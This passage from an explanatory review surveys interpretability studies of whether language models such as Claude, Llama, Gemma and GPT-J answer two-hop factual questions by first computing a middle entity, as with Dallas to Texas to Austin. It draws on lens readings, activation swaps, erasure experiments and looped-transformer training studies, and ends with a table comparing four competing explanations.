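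Liu and colleagues tested which states matter by adding noise to the subject's embedding and copying the resulting activations into a normal run, one location at a time. In GPT-J, early-layer activations at the last few tokens affected the answer more than those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, early-layer activations at the last few tokens had much less effect than those at the subject. Liu and colleagues conclude that early layers recall many related facts, including possible final answers, with different probabilities, and that later attention layers select from them. This is a version of the parallel account. However, adding noise shows only where a model keeps relevant information, and identifying that information would require a swap.

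### Some questions show a middle step and others don't

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) compared 18 kinds of two-step task, mainly in Llama 3 3B. They gave the model ten examples of each task and then a new input. They used the logit lens to check whether the middle answer ranked highly at any layer. They included only questions for which the model got each step and the full question right.

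When the task was to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite was clearly readable before the Spanish answer, but nothing in the readings pointed to the director when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director. In 82% of all the examples, the sign of the middle answer was either very strong or very weak. The strength of that sign was only weakly related to accuracy on a task (r² = 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship).

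Failing to find the director with the logit lens doesn't prove that the model used a direct route, because the lens finds only answers stored in the format of the output layer. But Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a version of Patchscopes, and they report that an intervention on the hidden states supported the same division.

They also found a property that predicts which tasks lack a middle step. For some tasks, adding the same vector to each input's embedding approximately gives the output layer's weights for the right answer. The better this worked for a task, the weaker the sign of a middle answer (r² = 0.65). So a model that goes directly from films to years may have learned one general relation between them rather than memorised each pair.

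### Swapping Texas for California

Anthropic's researchers ran the best-known test of the Dallas question on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that relied only on a link between Dallas and Austin would still have answered "Austin", because the prompt had not changed.

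*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a larger set of swaps that use directions from the Jacobian lens. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens's readings, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

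Gurnee and colleagues then tested 50 two-hop prompts. For each prompt, they replaced the middle entity at every token position with a random one from the same category. They counted the replacement as a success if the answer matching the new entity became the model's top prediction.

| Model | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |

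The spider direction might already contain some of the answer 8, in which case the swap would change the answer without any second step. To check this, the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If the spider swap worked only because its direction contained the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Swaps of the middle entity took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which suggests the model uses the middle entity before it has computed the answer.

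The result might also depend on the lens, so the researchers built a second direction for each middle entity without using the lens. They averaged the hidden states from several prompts that implied the same entity in different ways, and subtracted the average for all the entities. They then split each direction into a part made from 25 lens directions and a remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | Swaps that changed the answer as predicted (90 prompts) |
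|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part of the averaged direction made from lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The lens part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the averaged direction's variance but produced most of its effect. The remainder seems to work mainly by causing later layers to write the new entity into the lens directions.

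In a further experiment, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". Because the same edit led to different answers, later layers must have combined it with the question. This counts against the simpler explanation that adding "California" promotes "Sacramento" in any context because the two words often occur together. However, across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. These prompts named the entity outright, so they test only the second step.

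Middle answers also guided Claude in tasks other than factual recall. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the readings. Swapping it for "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Khandelwal and Pavlick similarly found readable English opposites in Llama. When Claude completed a rhyming couplet, "fight" appeared as the planned rhyme before the second line began. Replacing it with "light" changed both the rhyme and the word before it, from "coming fight" to "morning light".

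### Deleting the middle step

If the model can reach the answer only by the two-step route, removing the middle entity should make it fail. Gurnee and colleagues tested a broader version of this on Sonnet 4.5. At every token, they erased the ten strongest lens directions across a band of layers. They left in place the directions for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the answer itself.

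The unaltered model answered nearly all the two-hop prompts correctly. Erasing the directions over the widest band of layers reduced its accuracy on these prompts to almost zero, but barely affected its performance on multiple-choice questions and grammar judgements. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, as we would expect if writing the steps replaces some of the internal work.

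The deletion is weaker evidence for a middle step than the swaps, because it removed much more than the middle entity. It may have damaged recall in general, which would break a direct route from Dallas to Austin too. In the full paper, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, also fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, although Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve these directions.

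### Repeating the swaps on open models

Anthropic ran all of these experiments on Claude, its own product. Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights, so they can't repeat the experiments exactly. But Anthropic has released code for the method, and other researchers have tried it on models with public weights.

The closest replication, *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), tested the Dallas question on Google's Gemma-3-4B-it. The Jacobian lens ranked "Texas" highly at the "Dallas" token from layer 6 of 34. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at that token in layer 21 changed the answer from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). In a wider set of questions about the capital of the state or country containing a city, swaps at the city's token could redirect the answer 92% to 98% of the time.

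The state or country was also readable at the last token, just before the answer, but the model did not use it there. In the Dallas example, "Texas" was the top word at that position at layer 25. On related questions that named a country and asked for its capital, swaps at the country's token stopped working after layer 21 or 22, because later tokens already had the information they needed from it. A researcher who looked only at the last token would therefore find the right middle entity where changing it has no effect. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* counts a model as using the middle entity if it is readable at either of two positions, and this result suggests that test is too generous. Liu and colleagues measured the order of entities at the last token in other models, and the result also makes that order less informative about whether a model took two steps.

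Zahedi and colleagues wrote the swap as

h′ = h − (h · d_old)d_old + s|h · d_old|d_new,

where h is the hidden state, d_old and d_new are the directions for the two words, and s is the strength. The Dallas example used a strength of 4, so the edit added four times as much "California" as the "Texas" it removed. An edit this strong could overwhelm a weaker direct route to "Austin". A cleaner test for a parallel route would remove "Texas", put nothing in its place, and measure how much of the probability of "Austin" survived.

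Failed swaps are also hard to interpret, because the edit may be too weak or point in the wrong direction. On the questions that named a country, swapping the country's lens direction worked for 73% of pairs, while copying the whole hidden state from a prompt about the other country worked for 99%. For opposites and translations, lens swaps worked at most 7% of the time, while copying the whole state worked 80% to 88% of the time. The lens seems to be worse at finding words with many meanings. The 30% to 46% of swaps that failed in Claude may therefore include many cases where the model did use the middle entity.

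Other replications cover less of the claim. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 open models of 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's lens direction halfway through the model made that word the top prediction for at least 92% of the words tested. This confirms that the directions influence what models write, but not that models use them for intermediate steps. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the method to models that take images as well as text, and reported that changing a concept can redirect the model's answer when a question needs several steps.

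### Why a model can know both facts and still fail

Large language models often fail to combine facts they know. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often this happens on four tasks, counting only examples where the model got each step right. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to combine the steps in 72% of cases, and the largest, with 405 billion, failed in 39%. Models that write out their reasoning first did better. OpenAI's o4-mini failed in 18% of cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

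Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied such failures in a small transformer trained from scratch. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained the model on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on two-hop questions built from only 95% of the facts, so the model saw the other 5% only as single facts. They then tested it on combinations it had never seen.

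| First fact appeared in two-hop training | Second fact appeared in two-hop training | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect accuracy after long training |
| No | Yes | Clear improvement later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The first row is good evidence that transformers can learn to take two steps, because the model can't have stored a direct answer to a combination that wasn't in its training data. The third row shows that this ability doesn't automatically extend to every fact the model has learned.

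Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by where the model stores each fact. In the Dallas example, the lower layers work out "Texas" by layer 5 of 8, and the upper layers then have to find its capital. But when the model learned "the capital of Texas is Austin" as a single fact, the word "Texas" was in the input, so the lower layers could find "Austin" and the upper layers only had to pass it on. The upper layers therefore never learned to look up the capital when "Texas" first appears at layer 5.

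Two experiments support this account. For single facts, a linear formula predicted the final hidden state almost perfectly from the state at layer 5, as we would expect if the upper layers do little more than pass the answer on. The same kind of formula worked much less well for two-hop questions. The researchers also replaced the middle entity's hidden state with that entity's hidden state from an unrelated fact. Late in training, the model usually still answered correctly after this replacement, but it performed worse when they replaced the state with random noise.

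If the problem is that the upper layers lack facts stored lower down, running the same layers twice should help. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, a design called a looped transformer. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was new to two-hop questions, and to 84% when both were. With natural-language facts drawn from Wikidata, accuracy was 79% and 66%, respectively.

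In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that looping isn't always enough. Their looped and standard transformers almost never answered a two-hop question if its middle entity hadn't appeared in any two-hop training question. This is a harder test than the earlier study's, where the middle entity would usually have appeared in other two-hop questions, even if the particular fact had not. Zhang and Chen's models also had to predict every token in the training text, as language models do, not only the answers.

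They then designed a looped model that passes the middle entity to the second loop in the same form as an input word. Two of its three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. When the model was trained on every token, its accuracy rose and then declined. It could still recall both facts, and the decline came from the second step.

When looped models do combine facts, the evidence for middle steps is strong. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont et al., 2026) studied a model that runs the same four layers six times and answers questions with many hops. The middle entities became readable in the order they appear in the chain. Replacing the part of the hidden state that encoded one entity changed the entities that followed and the final answer. As a control, the researchers took the replacement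 from a question that reached the same entity in a different way. The answer then stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases, so the later steps depended on the entity and hardly at all on how the model had reached it.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to large language models, which train on text where the same facts appear in many combinations. One result suggests that ordinary training doesn't easily produce a general ability to answer two-step questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-step question. However, the prompt supplied all the facts, so the test measured how well the models combined facts while reading, not how well they recalled them.

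### How the four explanations compare

The table summarises how each explanation fares. "Ruled out" applies only to the questions on which researchers obtained the result.

| Result | Two steps in order | Direct association | Both in parallel | Guess from co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The middle entity is readable early at the subject (Llama 3 8B, Gemma) | Expected | Possible | Expected | Possible |
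| The answer is readable first in 37% of two-hop cases (Llama 3 8B) | Unexpected | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The director is unreadable in questions about films (Llama 3 3B) | Unexpected | Expected | Possible | Expected |
| Swapping the middle entity changes the answer to match (Claude, Gemma) | Expected | Ruled out | Expected | Ruled out |
| Erasing lens directions ends two-hop success (Claude) | Expected | Unexpected, unless recall in general is damaged | Unexpected, unless recall in general is damaged | Unexpected, unless recall in general is damaged |
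| New combinations of practised facts succeed (small trained models) | Expected | Ruled out | Expected | Ruled out |
| Models fail to combine facts they know | Possible | Expected | Possible | Expected |

The evidence for a middle step is strongest for questions about the capital of the state or country containing a city. In Gemma-3-4B-it, swaps run by researchers outside the company that made the model worked on nearly all such questions. In the Claude 4.5 models, swaps succeeded on 54% to 70% of two-hop prompts, so the evidence is good for those prompts and unclear for the rest. When the question asked for a word's opposite in another language, researchers could read the English opposite in both Llama 3 3B and Claude. Swapping it changed Claude's answer, though only in a single example.

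A direct route is more likely when Llama 3 3B gives the birth year of a film's director. It may also contribute in weaker models such as GPT-J, especially on questions with more steps, where early activations near the end of the prompt had a large effect on the answer.

For Dallas itself, Gemma and Claude 3.5 Haiku almost certainly use Texas. We can't tell from the swaps whether the models look up the state to answer the question or recall it whenever they read "Dallas". The swaps also don't rule out a weaker direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" that operates at the same time.
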